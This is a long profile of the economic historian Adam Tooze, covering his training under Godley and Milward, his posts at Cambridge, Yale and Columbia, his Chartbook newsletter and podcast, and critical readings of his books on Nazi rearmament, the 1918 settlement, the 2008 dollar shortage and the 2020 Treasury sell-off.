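# Adam Tooze: career, books and the path to writing about AI

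## Education, university posts, newsletter and podcast

Adam Tooze is a London-born economic historian who teaches at Columbia University in New York. He trained as an economist, became known for a history of the Nazi economy, *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), and has since written about war debts, bank failures, the pandemic and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Though he is not a computer scientist, people read him on AI because building it takes chips, electricity and data centers on a scale that strains capital markets and involves governments. He has studied for about thirty years how states and firms pay for projects that large, and what happens when the money runs short.

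Economic history is the study of past economies and of how production, trade and money shaped politics and war. Tooze mostly approaches it as political economy, studying who owns, pays for and controls an activity, and what that lets them do. He gave an example in a 2020 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Adam Tooze on our Financial Past and Future (Ep. 95)*, on Conversations with Tyler. In the 1920s Britain went back to the gold standard at the pound's prewar value. John Maynard Keynes objected that the rate was too high and would put people out of work. Tooze thinks Keynes was right about the jobs but that this did not settle the argument, because employment was not the government's priority. The government wanted to protect the people who had lent it money in 1914, and it wanted falling prices to weaken the railway workers, miners and dockers, whose unions could together paralyze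 the country. Even so, Tooze called himself "a confirmed liberal Keynesian" in the same conversation.

### From economics to history

Tooze spent part of his childhood in Heidelberg, West Germany, and graduated in economics from King's College, Cambridge, in the summer of 1989. In his first year there, he was mentored by Wynne Godley, who had worked at the Treasury from 1956 to 1970 before becoming a fellow of King's and head of Cambridge's Department of Applied Economics, according to *Wynne Godley* in the London Review of Books.

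Godley's economics began from bookkeeping. Lavoie and Zezza, in *Sound Accounting and Uncompromising Vision* (2026), reduce it to the rule that everything must add up: every payment comes from somewhere and goes somewhere, and every financial asset is somebody else's debt. For a whole country the rule becomes

private balance + public balance + foreign balance = 0

where each balance is what a sector takes in minus what it spends. Suppose the government collects 2 percent of national income more than it spends, and foreigners sell the country 4 percent more than they buy from it. Households and firms must then be spending 6 percent more than they earn, and they can keep that up only by borrowing or by running down what they own. Godley read the American boom of the 1990s this way and warned in 1999 that the private borrowing could not last. Lavoie and Zezza, who both worked with him, credit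 him with foreseeing the 2001 recession and the crash of 2007–2008, and so do Zezza and Shipman (2020), in *Wynne Godley*. The equation alone cannot do that much. It shows that somebody's debts are growing, and the forecaster still has to judge when lenders will stop.

In the acknowledgements to *Crashed*, his 2018 book on the financial crisis, Tooze recalls how Godley introduced a group of students to "a highly idiosyncratic brand of economics." He also credits Godley's way of tracking how money moves between the private, public and foreign sectors with influencing the book.

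He still left economics. In a 2022 questionnaire for INOMICS's *Into the Economist's Mind*, he attributed this largely to the "toxic masculinity" of his training, which he found both unpleasant and intellectually unproductive. He also described himself as "profoundly at odds" with the Real Business Cycle school, which explains booms and slumps mainly by shocks to what an economy can produce and gives little role to banks or panics. He went first to the Free University of Berlin, where he saw the Cold War end, and then to the London School of Economics (LSE), where he finished a doctorate in economic history in 1996.

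Tooze's supervisor at the LSE was Alan Milward. Lynch and Guirao (2011), in *The implicit theory of historical change*, portray him as a historian who treated the state as one of the strongest forces behind economic change, and who read government archives alongside statistics that other historians often ignored. Milward's early work was on the German war economy. He thought there were hardly any reliable figures for arms production's share of the economy from 1939 to 1941, and he showed how misleading the official wartime indices could be. His distrust of these statistics may have influenced Tooze's thesis, but this is an inference from the two men's work and is not based on any statement by Tooze.

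The thesis, *Official Statistics and Economic Governance in Interwar Germany*, examined where economic statistics come from. Nobody can observe a national economy directly, so someone has to assemble a picture of it from counts and estimates. In *Chartbook 341 On thinking in medias res*, an interview from the summer of 2024, Tooze said he wanted to explain how a particular network of people, at a particular moment, produced the GDP, inflation and unemployment figures that everyone now takes for granted. He borrowed the approach from Bruno Latour, the French sociologist who studied how scientists and their instruments make facts. Once the figures existed, they changed how Germany was run. Cabinets timed their meetings to follow the release of key data, since ministers saw no point in meeting before they knew the level of unemployment.

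Tooze thinks the numbers can still describe something real. He compares a statistic to a car's speedometer, which is informative because a mechanism connects it to the car's motion. A speedometer can also be very inaccurate, which was Milward's complaint about the wartime indices. The thesis grew into Tooze's first book, *Statistics and the German State* (2001), and he still asks how somebody made a number before he uses it.

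### Cambridge, Yale and Columbia

Tooze taught history at Cambridge from 1996 to 2009, where he became a Reader, the rank just below professor, and was a fellow of Jesus College. Yale then appointed him Barton M. Biggs Professor, and he also led the university's program in International Security Studies until 2015.

His biographies give different titles for that job. Columbia University's *Adam Tooze*, on its Committee on Global Thought site, lists him as Co-Director. Columbia University's *Adam Tooze* for its World Leaders Forum lists him as Director, succeeding the historian Paul Kennedy, and *Adam Tooze* from Bruegel, the Brussels economics think tank, also lists him as Director. "Director" has more support, but short biographies are often copied from one another, and Tooze himself chairs the committee that lists him as Co-Director. He therefore ran the program but may have shared the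 job for some or all of that time.

Tooze joined Columbia's history department in the summer of 2015, and the university named him that year as the incoming director of its European Institute. He was the Kathryn and Shelby Cullom Davis professor of history by 2021, when the American Academy in Berlin listed that post and the directorship. The Academy's entry does not mention the Committee on Global Thought, so he probably became its chair later. In August 2026 Columbia listed him in all three posts and as a nonresident scholar at Carnegie Europe, a foreign-policy institute.

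Tooze was a visiting professor of military history at West Point, the US Army's academy, in February 2011. According to Columbia University, he also sat on the academic panels responsible for the histories of Germany's finance and economics ministries, and contributed to an advisory panel of the National Intelligence Council, which prepares long-range assessments for the US government.

### Chartbook

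Most people who read Tooze on current events now do so through Chartbook, a newsletter started in 2020 on Substack, a platform where writers sell subscriptions directly to readers. In *Chartbook by Adam Tooze*, he explains that it began as a series of charts, but he found himself writing essays instead, often to extend a magazine article or use historical research he had not published elsewhere. He likes that the results are "incomplete and somewhat raw", and writes that the loose form is letting him reach "a synthesis of interests and ideas that has eluded me" in earlier work.

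The newsletter consists of two series. The core series is the numbered essays, which are free to read. Number 477 appeared on 3 October 2026 and number 478 on 16 October, a slower pace than the average of one every four or five days since the newsletter began. *Chartbook 478 Money and Empire* (Tooze, 2026) is fairly typical. It begins as a tribute to the economist Perry Mehrling, who died in 2026, then discusses his biography of Charles Kindleberger, the historian of the Great Depression, and goes on to an argument about money. Tooze sides with Kindleberger, who saw world finance as a network of private balance sheets that crosses borders, whereas most accounts treat countries as separate units that trade with one another. This view also differs considerably from that of Godley, whose calculations cover a single nation.

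The other series, Top Links, is a digest of other people's work. A typical issue opens with a painting, followed by a few headlines, each with an extract from the press and sometimes a remark by Tooze. The topics vary widely. *Top Links 1219 Don't fight the bond market* (Tooze, 2026) included a warning about government debt, Ethiopia's drone war, the towers of Paris and the risks in "neoclouds," the young companies that rent out computing power for AI. *IMF caves to USA on chief economist* (Tooze, 2026) led with a *Financial Times* report that the International Monetary Fund had dropped its first choice for chief economist over his criticism of American tariffs.

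When he set out the terms, Tooze promised links every two or three days in normal weeks, but he now sends them about once a day. *Top Links 1203 Eichengreen on de-dollarisation* (Tooze, 2026) went out on 24 August 2026 and issue 1273 on 2 November, which makes seventy issues in seventy days. Paying readers get the links for $5 a month or $50 a year, though some issues don't require payment. The September issue on the IMF was open to all, and *The relentless, totalising machine of American finance* (Tooze, 2026), from 23 October, required only a free subscription. The newsletter had run to 1,776 issues by about mid-October, according to *Chartbook*, its entry in the newsletter directory Reletter. Roughly seven in ten of those must have been links rather than essays.

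*Chartbook*'s subscriber count is uncertain. YesPress, an online profile site, gave the latest dated total, "more than 181,000," in April 2026. Sidestack's undated directory entry for the newsletter lists over 129,000 free subscribers and over 10,000 paying ones, and Reletter puts the paying readers in the "tens of thousands." All three are outside sites, and it is unclear how they got their figures. It seems safe to say that the newsletter has at least 100,000 subscribers, at least 10,000 of them paying, but not to give a more exact figure.

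### Ones and Tooze

The podcast began in September 2021. Tooze makes it with Cameron Abadi, a deputy editor at the American magazine *Foreign Policy*, where Tooze writes a column on economics. Each week they take two data points, one from the headlines and one from anywhere, and discuss the history and economics behind them. *"Ones and Tooze" Podcast Live Taping*, a notice on Washington's tourism site, gives China's GDP and the number of hot dogs Americans buy in a year as examples. It also cites "millions of downloads," a promotional claim but a plausible one for a weekly show of that age.

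Foreign Policy has published the podcast *Ones and Tooze* since 2021, and the format has not changed. In June 2026 the show still carried its original description and had reached 251 episodes, about one a week. The only visible addition is an occasional separate bonus segment, such as one in May 2026 on Zohran Mamdani's first months as mayor of New York.

### Who reads him

Two magazine profiles from 2022 describe Tooze's audience as it grew that year, when the pandemic, inflation and the war in Ukraine had left many people looking for someone to explain events. The profiles are based on interviews rather than data on who was reading him.

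New York Magazine's *The Cult of Adam Tooze* (2022) described a following of mostly young, left-leaning men who spent hours on Twitter and went by "Tooze Bros" or "Tooze Boys." One of them, Henry Williams, had taken a year off from Columbia after Bernie Sanders lost the Democratic primaries and the campus closed. He heard Tooze compare the new crisis with 2008 on a Bloomberg podcast, then read all of his books. The magazine judged that Tooze gave such readers a sense of mastery more than a single piercing idea. It cited a March 2022 piece on whether Germany could boycott Russian energy, in which he combined work by scientists and economists with German politics and concluded that a boycott would be hard but perhaps possible. The quantitative work that won him this audience had helped him less among historians. Tooze once observed that work with quantitative sources had become "a minority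 interest" in their field and sometimes met with hostility.

Annie Lowrey's profile for *The Atlantic* followed in July 2022, and History News Network ran it for historians under the title *The Crisis Historian Has Bad News About the Crisis*. Lowrey found loyal readers in Washington, London, Paris and Brussels and on Wall Street, where some money managers traded on data that Tooze had found. She likened Chartbook to the research notes that investment banks send their clients, only bloggier and more academic. She also wrote that he had been "an obscure academic" not long before, which is an exaggeration, since he had held named chairs at Yale and Columbia and won a Wolfson History Prize. Her account of the timing is more convincing. Tooze told her that the pandemic was the first crisis in which his work, his life and his sense of history all merged, and the pandemic brought him thousands of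 new readers.

Tooze also learned from people in finance. "Historians are professionals about the past but amateurs about the present," he told Gregory McNamee of *Kirkus Reviews*. To study the present, he had turned to Twitter and to people in finance whose job is to work out what happens next. He called macrofinance, the study of how financial markets and the wider economy affect each other, his "point of re-entry into economics" after 2008. Tooze (2022), in *The Cult of Adam Tooze*, advised anyone who wants to analyze capitalism critically to "stick with the trouble, stay inside the machine." The drawback is that people with billions at stake, though well informed, attend to what moves prices, so a writer who learns about the present from them has to look elsewhere for whatever does not.

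Tooze's audience now extends to China. He lectured at two universities in Shanghai in 2024, and the Chinese business publication Caixin runs his columns in Chinese under the heading *亚当·图兹*. In a June 2026 column, he asked why the AI boom was pushing American shares to record highs while energy stayed expensive and consumers struggled.

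## Books on Germany and the two world wars

*Statistics and the German State* (2001) extends the history in Tooze's thesis to the end of the Nazi regime. Around 1900, governments had almost none of today's economic statistics. Tooze describes how, by 1944, German officials were using the full modern range to run a war.

The Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, spent heavily on research into the economy as a whole, and the Nazis used the results for an experiment in planning. To divide a country's steel between tank factories and shipyards, an official needs to know how much steel there is, who uses it and what they make from it. He can then give one firm less so that another gets more. This kind of rationing is central to Tooze's second book, as is the question of whether to believe the officials' figures.

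### A poor country rearms

*The Wages of Destruction* (2006) won the Wolfson History Prize and the Longman/History Today prize for book of the year. Tooze begins by denying that Nazi Germany was rich. In the preface he calls its income per head in the 1930s middling by European standards and comparable in modern terms to that of Iran or South Africa.

In *Chartbook Newsletter 25*, Tooze looked back on the book and gave different explanations for Germany's gaps with the United States and Britain. American factories produced far more per worker than German ones. British factories did not, but Britain had long since moved most of its labor off small farms. Germany had not, and in the 1940s more Germans worked on farms than served in the armed forces.

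Tooze later returned to the comparison between Germany and the United States in *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom* (2016), written with the economic historian Cristiano Ristuccia. They counted the machine tools installed in both countries' metalworking industries between 1929 and 1944, by type. Both countries used similar machines in different proportions, so the old contrast between American mass production and flexible European workshops is too simple. The United States still widened its lead in key areas of mass production during the war.

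The American economy was also much bigger. Figures from the book, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Thoughts on David Frum's Excellent Review*, put it at about twice the size of Germany's just before the First World War and almost four times by 1943. Hitler worried about this as early as 1928, when he wrote that Germany could match America only by conquering land in the East on the scale of the American continent.

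That required an army, so between January 1933 and the Munich crisis in the autumn of 1938, the regime raised the military's share of national output from less than 1 percent to almost 20 percent. Tooze writes in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that no capitalist state had ever shifted so much of its output so quickly in peacetime. Putting six million unemployed people to work made the shift easier, but it could not remove the foreign-exchange constraint, which means that a country can import only as much as it can pay for with the foreign currency it earns or borrows.

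Germany imported much of its iron ore, copper, rubber and oil, along with some of its food. It could borrow very little, so it had to pay for these imports by exporting, and its exports required the same steel and skilled workers as its weapons. Steel used in a tank could not go into a machine for sale in Sweden, which left less foreign currency to buy ore for more steel. The government had to protect exports and cut civilian consumption, or accept fewer tanks later.

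In 1934 a shortage of foreign currency nearly destabilized the Nazi regime. It imposed exchange controls, and from 1937 it also rationed steel, so the army, navy, air force, exporters and builders had to compete for quotas. Many cities had been quietly rationing butter and meat since 1935. Tooze thinks the controls worked, in the sense that the 1934 crisis did not recur, but they only affected who went short.

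Tooze gives four reasons why business put up with all this. The Depression had broken its political power, it liked the profits and the hostility to labor that came with the regime, the state used open force selectively, and firms were too divided to resist together. The German essay *Wages of Destruction?* praises much of the book but finds no argument in it about the widening rift between big companies and the regime, which had opened before the last months of 1943. Tooze did not miss the rift completely, since he describes businessmen protesting against the arms ministry's brutal interventions in 1944. But his four reasons are better at explaining why business cooperated than why it later pulled away.

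### Why Hitler went to war in 1939

The arms programs kept growing anyway. Tooze told the historian and broadcaster Laurence Rees that the army's 1936 program was unsustainable. One German arms expert expected that by 1939 the country would have to slow the program, stop it or go to war. In the autumn of 1938 the air force added a plan for 20,000 aircraft, which would have taken about a third of gross domestic product in peacetime. Within months the regime had to cut back because it could not pay for the imports.

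It was a bad moment for Germany to slow its rearmament, because Britain, France, the United States and the Soviet Union were all speeding up theirs. Germany was losing its advantage in the arms race it had started. Hitler had also failed to get Italy and Japan to join Germany in threatening Britain. Then, in August 1939, the pact with Stalin removed the danger of a second front and protected Germany from the worst effects of a blockade. Germany's position was as good as it was likely to get, and Tooze concludes that Hitler had nothing to gain by waiting.

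This reasoning only works for someone who already believes that war with the West is unavoidable and that the only choice is when to fight. Tooze attributes Hitler's belief to ideology. From 1938 Hitler saw President Roosevelt as the chief agent of a Jewish conspiracy to destroy Germany, and he took British and French rearmament as proof that the threat was growing.

The American economist Robert J. Gordon (2009) reviewed the book for the *Journal of Economic History* and wrote a related essay titled "Did Economics Cause World War II?" In Tooze's account, economics did more to determine when the war began than to cause it. The shortage of imports gave Hitler a reason to fight in 1939 rather than 1942, but no reason to fight Britain and France at all.

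The British historian Richard Overy disputes even the timing. The fullest version of his case available here is a reader's summary on the Axis History Forum (2022), so his own wording may be more careful. According to the summary, Overy finds strain in the German economy of 1939 but no crisis, and no document to support Tooze's account of Hitler's motive. He thinks time was against the Allies, because Britain's gold reserves fell by almost half between spring 1938 and the outbreak of war, and democratic governments could not hold down consumption in peacetime as a dictatorship could.

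Part of this criticism does not apply to Tooze, who also denies that there was a crisis and claims only that Germany could not rearm any faster. British weakness does not refute him either, because both sides can believe that time is against them, and his argument depends on what Hitler believed.

The lack of documents is a bigger problem. Hitler did make the argument often, but mostly after September 1939, when he had good reason to present a gamble as a calculation. Tooze replies that Hitler faced a near-certain British and French declaration of war in September 1938 and again in August 1939, and backed down only the first time. That is good evidence that he accepted the risk of a wider war, but it doesn't establish why. Overy's objection therefore weakens the claim that the import squeeze drove Hitler's decision, but not the evidence that the squeeze existed.

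Other historians put more weight on Hitler's character. In ISSF's *Roundtable 2 13*, Imlay argues that "burning impatience" to build an empire, rather than the arms race, drove Hitler's decisions in 1939 and 1941. He was criticizing a book by Joe Maiolo that treats the arms race itself as a cause of the war. The criticism applies less to Tooze, who relies on Hitler's ideology to explain why the arms race seemed so threatening.

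### The planned starvation in the East

Tooze considers Germany's 1940 campaign against France an improvised gamble that could easily have lost it the war. He thinks the quick victory made some of Germany's shortages worse, even though it looked like an escape from these limits. Germany now controlled most of Western Europe, which lacked oil and animal feed and had trouble supplying coal, while the British navy blocked overseas trade. The nearest large supplies of grain and oil were in the Soviet Union.

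In the spring of 1941, before invading the Soviet Union, German ministries agreed on what historians call the Hunger Plan. Its chief author was Herbert Backe, a senior official in the food ministry. The planners calculated how much grain German-controlled Europe lacked and proposed to take it from the Soviet Union by cutting off supplies to Soviet cities. They expected tens of millions of people to die. Germany never carried out the plan in full, but it starved enormous numbers of Soviet prisoners of war and people in besieged Leningrad.

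Tooze treats racism as integral to the plan's economics. The food deficit was real, and the regime used a racial hierarchy to decide who would starve. By the spring of 1941, in Tooze's account, the regime was preparing a war against the civilians of Eastern Europe, beginning with the Jews. David Frum, an American political writer, explains the grain calculation clearly but oversimplifies the sequence when he says Hitler turned to the systematic murder of the Jews after failing to destroy the Red Army in 1941.

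Tooze also links the killing to the arms factories through food. In 1942 the regime brought millions of foreign workers into German industry and redistributed Europe's food to feed them and the German population. He argues that even the gassing of Poland's Jews that summer came to serve this purpose, because it left fewer people to feed.

### Albert Speer's "armaments miracle"

Albert Speer, Hitler's architect, became armaments minister in February 1942 and could soon show audiences a graph of steeply rising output. From 100 at the start of his tenure, the index rose to 230 in February 1944 and 330 that July. Speer credited his own methods, which he described as rationalizing production and letting industry run itself. Allied interrogators believed much of this in 1945. In the 1970s Speer, by then free and famous, still said that the gains had simply come too late.

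Tooze accepts that output rose but rejects the explanation. He thinks the supposed slump before Speer's arrival was largely a statistical illusion, and that looking only at arms output misses a huge wave of investment between 1939 and 1942. The New York Sun's *On the Eve Of Destruction* summarizes his view that priorities had shifted without production dropping.

His most detailed evidence concerns aircraft, which accounted for two-thirds of the index's last surge. In early 1944 the Air Ministry, which had run aircraft production until then, joined Speer's ministry in a new Fighter Staff. Monthly output rose from 1,323 aircraft in February to 3,538 by September. But even a simple fighter took six months to build, so the Fighter Staff's measures could not have had their full effect before August. Much of the increase up to July must have come from earlier decisions, including the Air Ministry's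 recruitment of about 560,000 workers in 1943. That autumn the ministry also drafted a production program that Speer's experts called unachievable, though they adopted a virtually identical one once they were in charge.

The rest came from shifting resources and from force. Speer told journalists in June 1944 that his ministry had moved capacity from tanks to aircraft. The factories adopted a 72-hour week, and the Fighter Staff made wide use of concentration camp prisoners, including Jews deported from Hungary. By that summer SS subcontractors were making an estimated 35 percent of the output credited to Messerschmitt's plant at Regensburg. Flossenbürg was one of the camps that supplied the plant, and at least 20,000 people died there and in its satellite camps.

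Speer finally resorted to lying. He added the expected output of the first week of August 1944 to July's total to make July a record month.

Other economic historians have reached similar conclusions from different records. In *Demystifying the German "Armament Miracle" During World War II*, Budrass, Scherner and Streb used the annual audits of seven firms that made up about half of the aircraft industry and found that the changes behind the upswing had taken place before the war. In *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II*, Scherner and Streb (2016) recalculated output and labor productivity for the arms industry and found no break in 1942, when Speer took over. They blame the apparent miracle on manipulation by Speer and his statisticians. Tooze, by contrast, told Rees that the tanks announced before 1944 had really been built. Both could be right, because a misleading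 index can be based on accurate tank counts.

None of it could have saved Germany. In 1944, its best year, Germany built 34,100 combat aircraft, while Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States together built 127,300.

In late June 1944, as the Red Army was breaking through on the Eastern Front and the Allies were ashore in Normandy, Speer spent three hours showing arms managers in Linz slides of his achievements. Tooze, who as a child lived near Speer in a village outside Heidelberg, has written that much of his critical project "can be summed up in relation to this scene." The audience could see the armaments index rising, but not the slave labor behind it or where the enemy's line stood. In the last months of the war, Speer's chief statistician, Rolf Wagenführ, collected the figures behind what Tooze calls the most influential account of the German war effort.

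### American credit and the peace after 1918

*The Deluge* (2014), which won the Los Angeles Times book prize in history, is about how the United States gained so much power over Europe. Foreign currency matters here too, but this time Germany's enemies are short of it. The historian Kevin Matthews, reviewing the book in *Reviews in History*, explains its argument at length before attacking it.

Britain, France and Russia needed American goods and had to pay for them in dollars. In 1915 they pooled their gold reserves to obtain loans, and in 1916 alone they signed contracts worth more than all of the United States' prewar export trade. This tied the United States to the Allies, because its industry was booming on their orders and they could probably repay their loans only if they won. Tooze thinks the American economy overtook the entire British Empire's in 1916.

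President Woodrow Wilson found this dependence alarming and wanted to use the credit to end the war without a winner. Tooze portrays him as more a nationalist than an idealist. The National's *Adam Tooze's powerful new history follows the roads not taken* describes this Wilson as wanting to preserve America's preeminence and keep it out of European entanglements. Early in 1917 he planned to press both sides into a "peace without victory," with the United States as arbiter. Germany then brought the United States into the war by resuming unrestricted submarine warfare and offering Mexico three American states in return for an alliance.

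After the First World War, the Allies owed large sums to America and counted on German reparations to help pay them. Germany could pay only if its economy recovered. Washington denied that the debts and the reparations were connected, and Congress refused to cancel any of the debt. Tariffs still protected much of the American market, which made it harder for Europeans to earn dollars there. The United States could therefore wreck any settlement by insisting on repayment, and nobody could make it take responsibility for a workable one.

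Tooze thinks things could have gone differently, but the book's reviewer in the London Review of Books complains that Tooze never spells out the circumstances in which the Allies could have taken another approach. The complaint is fair, since the book is so concerned with missed chances.

Early in 1920 the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, raised interest rates sharply to stop the inflation left over from the war. Prices fell around the world, which made debts harder to repay, and by the end of the year a fifth of American manufacturing workers had lost their jobs. Tooze calls this slump "perhaps the most underrated event in the history of the twentieth-century."

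Deflation hurt debtors by making their debts harder to repay. Someone who owes $100 when wheat costs $2 a bushel has to sell 50 bushels to repay it. If the price falls to $1, he has to sell 100 to repay the same debt. Governments that owed dollars were in the same position, and those that wanted to return to the gold standard also had to force down prices and wages at home. Britain began to do so at the end of 1919. Germany followed a decade later, and Tooze thinks its deflation opened the way for Hitler.

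The gold standard collapsed in 1931. Germany, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union then rearmed on a huge scale, which the final table of *The Deluge* shows, and this leads into *The Wages of Destruction*. Tooze wrote about the later period first, and this weakened *The Wages of Destruction*. He now thinks he should have treated Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union in parallel, as rival responses to the First World War. In that book the Soviet Union appears rather suddenly in 1941, as something the German army "encountered."

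### Errors in *The Deluge*

Matthews thinks Tooze had a story worth telling and made "a mess" of it. His easiest example to check is Tooze's statement that the slump of 1920 broke the momentum of unions including the AFL-CIO. Matthews is right that this is a mistake. The AFL-CIO was formed in 1955, when the American Federation of Labor merged with the Congress of Industrial Organizations, which itself dates from the 1930s. The mistake does not harm Tooze's argument, since the American Federation of Labor did exist in 1920.

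Some of the other errors are more serious. Tooze writes that Sir Henry Wilson, the head of the British army, wanted to send more than 100,000 troops to Ireland. Matthews could not identify the book cited for this, and he found no such proposal in Wilson's published letters. Tooze also claims that Britain's 1923 election centered on staying out of Europe, and Matthews objects that the parties fought it over free trade. The Times Higher Education review of *The Deluge* also criticizes the book for a timeline that jumps around and makes it hard to follow.

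One of Matthews's corrections affects the main argument. Tooze writes that it took American "pushing" to get Britain back onto the gold standard in 1925, but Matthews points out that British governments had been aiming for this since 1919, as Tooze says earlier in the book. If so, the return to gold is poor evidence of American power. In his 2020 conversation with Tyler Cowen, Tooze explained the return mainly by the influence of Britain's own creditors and unions, which is much closer to Matthews's view. Reviews in History published no reply from Tooze alongside the review. The argument about debts and deflation does not depend on the details Matthews corrects, but the passages on Britain and Ireland need checking against other histories.

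## Books on the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic

*Crashed* (2018) is about a shortage of dollars. Europe's banks needed them to repay short-term debts, but the European Central Bank (ECB) could create only euros. *The Deluge* describes an earlier shortage, when Britain and France needed dollars to buy American goods in wartime.

### How Europe's banks ran out of dollars

Tooze thinks the "true heart" of the 2008 crisis lay in what the banks owed, according to a review in La Vie des idées. Most accounts concentrate on what they owned, chiefly bad American mortgages. A bank can fund itself with deposits, which savers mostly leave alone, or with wholesale funding, money borrowed for short periods from other financial firms. American banks had plenty of dollar deposits, but *The Federal Reserve's Foreign Exchange Swap Lines* (Fleming and Klagge, 2010) reports that foreign banks had few,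 so they relied heavily on wholesale lenders to pay for their dollar assets.

Imagine a German bank that owns $100 billion of American mortgage bonds that pay out over many years. It has put in $10 billion of its own capital and borrows the other $90 billion for a month at a time. Usually the lenders renew their loans every month, and the bank earns more on the bonds than it pays in interest.

One month, lenders worried about mortgages refuse to renew $30 billion of the loans. The bank could sell bonds, but other banks are selling too, and the price has fallen to 80 cents on the dollar. To raise $30 billion, it has to sell bonds it bought for $37.5 billion. The sale costs it three-quarters of its capital. At the new price, its remaining bonds are worth only $50 billion, and it still owes $60 billion.

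| Billions of dollars | Before | If the bank sells bonds | If the ECB lends it dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage bonds, at purchase price | 100 | 62.5 | 100 |
| Wholesale borrowing | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Dollar loan from the ECB | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Capital | 10 | 2.5 | 10 |

In the last column, the ECB has to find $30 billion. Many central banks held fewer dollars in reserve than their banks turned out to need, and if they had sold their own currencies for dollars, they would have competed with the banks they were trying to help. The Federal Reserve solved the problem with swap lines, agreements under which one central bank lends its currency to another.

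At an exchange rate of $1.50 per euro, the ECB sells the Federal Reserve €20 billion for $30 billion. Both agree to reverse the trade on a set date at the same rate, so neither loses money if the exchange rate moves. The ECB lends the dollars to the German bank against collateral. When the bank repays, the ECB returns the dollars to the Federal Reserve with the interest it has earned and gets its euros back. If the bank fails, the ECB takes the loss.

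This gives the bank more time but does not improve the quality of its bonds. If the bonds eventually pay only 80 cents on the dollar, the bank loses $20 billion and is insolvent, whoever lent it the money. Fleming and Klagge stress that the Federal Reserve did not design the swaps to cover banks' losses or rebuild their capital.

The Federal Reserve opened the first swap lines in December 2007, for the ECB and the Swiss National Bank. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the Federal Reserve raised the combined limit from $67 billion to $620 billion within four weeks, then removed the limits for the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Switzerland and Japan. Fourteen central banks eventually had lines. Swaps outstanding peaked at more than $580 billion in the week ending 10 December 2008, over a quarter of the Federal Reserve's total assets.

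The swaps seem to have worked. Until August 2007 foreign banks paid about the same as American ones to borrow dollars in London. The gap between their rates reached a record after Lehman failed, and the October announcement of unlimited dollars hardly reduced it. It began to close in November, when the dollars were reaching the banks, and had almost disappeared by late January. But the Federal Reserve was running other rescue programs at the same time, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the swaps alone.

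The American journalist Robert Kuttner, reviewing *Crashed* in the New York Review of Books (2018), cites much larger sums for the rescue as a whole, "running into the tens of trillions of dollars," including $6.18 trillion for a single lending program. These sums must count a short loan again each time the borrower renewed it, because if $580 billion was about a quarter of the Federal Reserve's assets, those assets totaled only around $2.3 trillion.

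### A transatlantic crisis

Before 2008, American officials feared that China, which had lent the United States enormous sums, would stop buying US government bonds. The French economist Cédric Durand, in New Left Review's *In the Crisis Cockpit*, recounts how Tooze shows them preparing for "the wrong crisis."

The usual statistics made this mistake easy. China sold America far more than it bought, so its lending appeared in the trade figures. A European bank that borrowed $10 billion in New York and put it into American mortgages sent the money straight back, so the two flows canceled out. The danger was visible only in the balance sheets of individual banks. According to Jacobin's introduction to *All That Was Solid*, an interview with Tooze, he took this approach from economists including Hyun Song Shin and Perry Mehrling.

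On this view, the crisis was European from the beginning. In August 2007, more than a year before Lehman failed, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value what they held. Tooze puts bank liabilities at under 100 percent of national income in the United States, about 400 percent in France and 500 percent in Britain. These figures measure the size of the banks relative to their countries' economies, and they show how hard it would be for a European government to rescue its own banks. The American figure is lower partly because American borrowers rely more on bond markets than on banks. The figures don't measure how indebted the banks themselves were, though La Vie des idées takes them as evidence that European banks were more heavily indebted than their Wall Street rivals.

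Tooze argues that the 2008 crash made the dollar more important, because the world's banks had learned that only the Federal Reserve could save them. Many Europeans had expected the crash to weaken America, and President Nicolas Sarkozy of France said that it was "a multipolar world now." The Federal Reserve gave swap lines to Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore, but not to China or Russia. Tooze doubts that America and China will ever share the kind of interests that justified the lines to Europe.

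### The euro crisis and politics after 2016

The euro crisis began little more than a year after Lehman failed, and Tooze thinks it grew out of the earlier crisis. The clearest case is Ireland, whose government took over its banks' losses and then needed a rescue itself. Elsewhere the recession widened budget deficits, and investors demanded higher interest from the weaker governments. Tooze concludes that the eurozone "was saved by its belated Americanization." The Federal Reserve was buying American government bonds on a huge scale, but in his view the ECB bought far too few European ones until its president, Mario Draghi, promised in 2012 to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro.

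Greece fits this account less well. Kuttner recalls that the outgoing Greek government had reported a deficit of 3.7 percent when the real one was about 12 percent, and that it had falsified its books before the crash. The banking crisis made the debts Greece already had harder to manage. Draghi's promise also did little for the Greeks, whose creditors kept demanding cuts.

Tooze also traces the political upheavals of 2016 and after to the financial rescue. He calls the American bailouts "spectacularly lopsided." They saved the banks, while homeowners who owed more than their houses were worth got little help, and the richest 1 percent received 95 percent of the growth that followed. A former Federal Reserve governor, reviewing the book for The American Prospect, remembers financiers in New York offering thanks for "ending" the crisis in 2012. The next day, in Cleveland, the governor saw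 packs of dogs scavenging at a boarded-up factory. The governor connects this neglect to Donald Trump's campaign.

The crash helps to explain why so many voters were angry, but not which parties they turned to. Portugal went through a harsh version of the same crisis, yet by 2018 it had a left-wing government with a working majority, the only one in the European Union according to Kuttner.

### *Shutdown* and the market for American government debt

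Tooze was writing a book about climate change when the pandemic began. He wrote *Shutdown* (2021) instead, while the events it describes were still going on. Its most important financial episode is the sell-off of US government bonds in March 2020.

In a normal panic, investors sell risky assets and buy Treasuries, which they can easily turn back into cash. In March 2020 so many investors needed cash at once that they sold Treasuries too. The sellers included foreign central banks, investment funds whose customers wanted their money back, and hedge funds that had bought bonds with borrowed money. Treasury prices fell, although they usually rise in a panic. This was dangerous beyond the bond market because lenders everywhere accept Treasuries as collateral and use Treasury interest rates as a benchmark for other loans.

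Banks usually buy the bonds that investors want to sell and hold them until they find a new buyer. In *History lessons*, an interview for *strategy+business* (Gross, 2021), Tooze said that limits on the size of banks' balance sheets had made this harder. Regulators had tightened such limits after 2008 to make banks safer. Banks did stay safe in 2020, which Tooze calls "a huge win," but the strain moved to the bond market.

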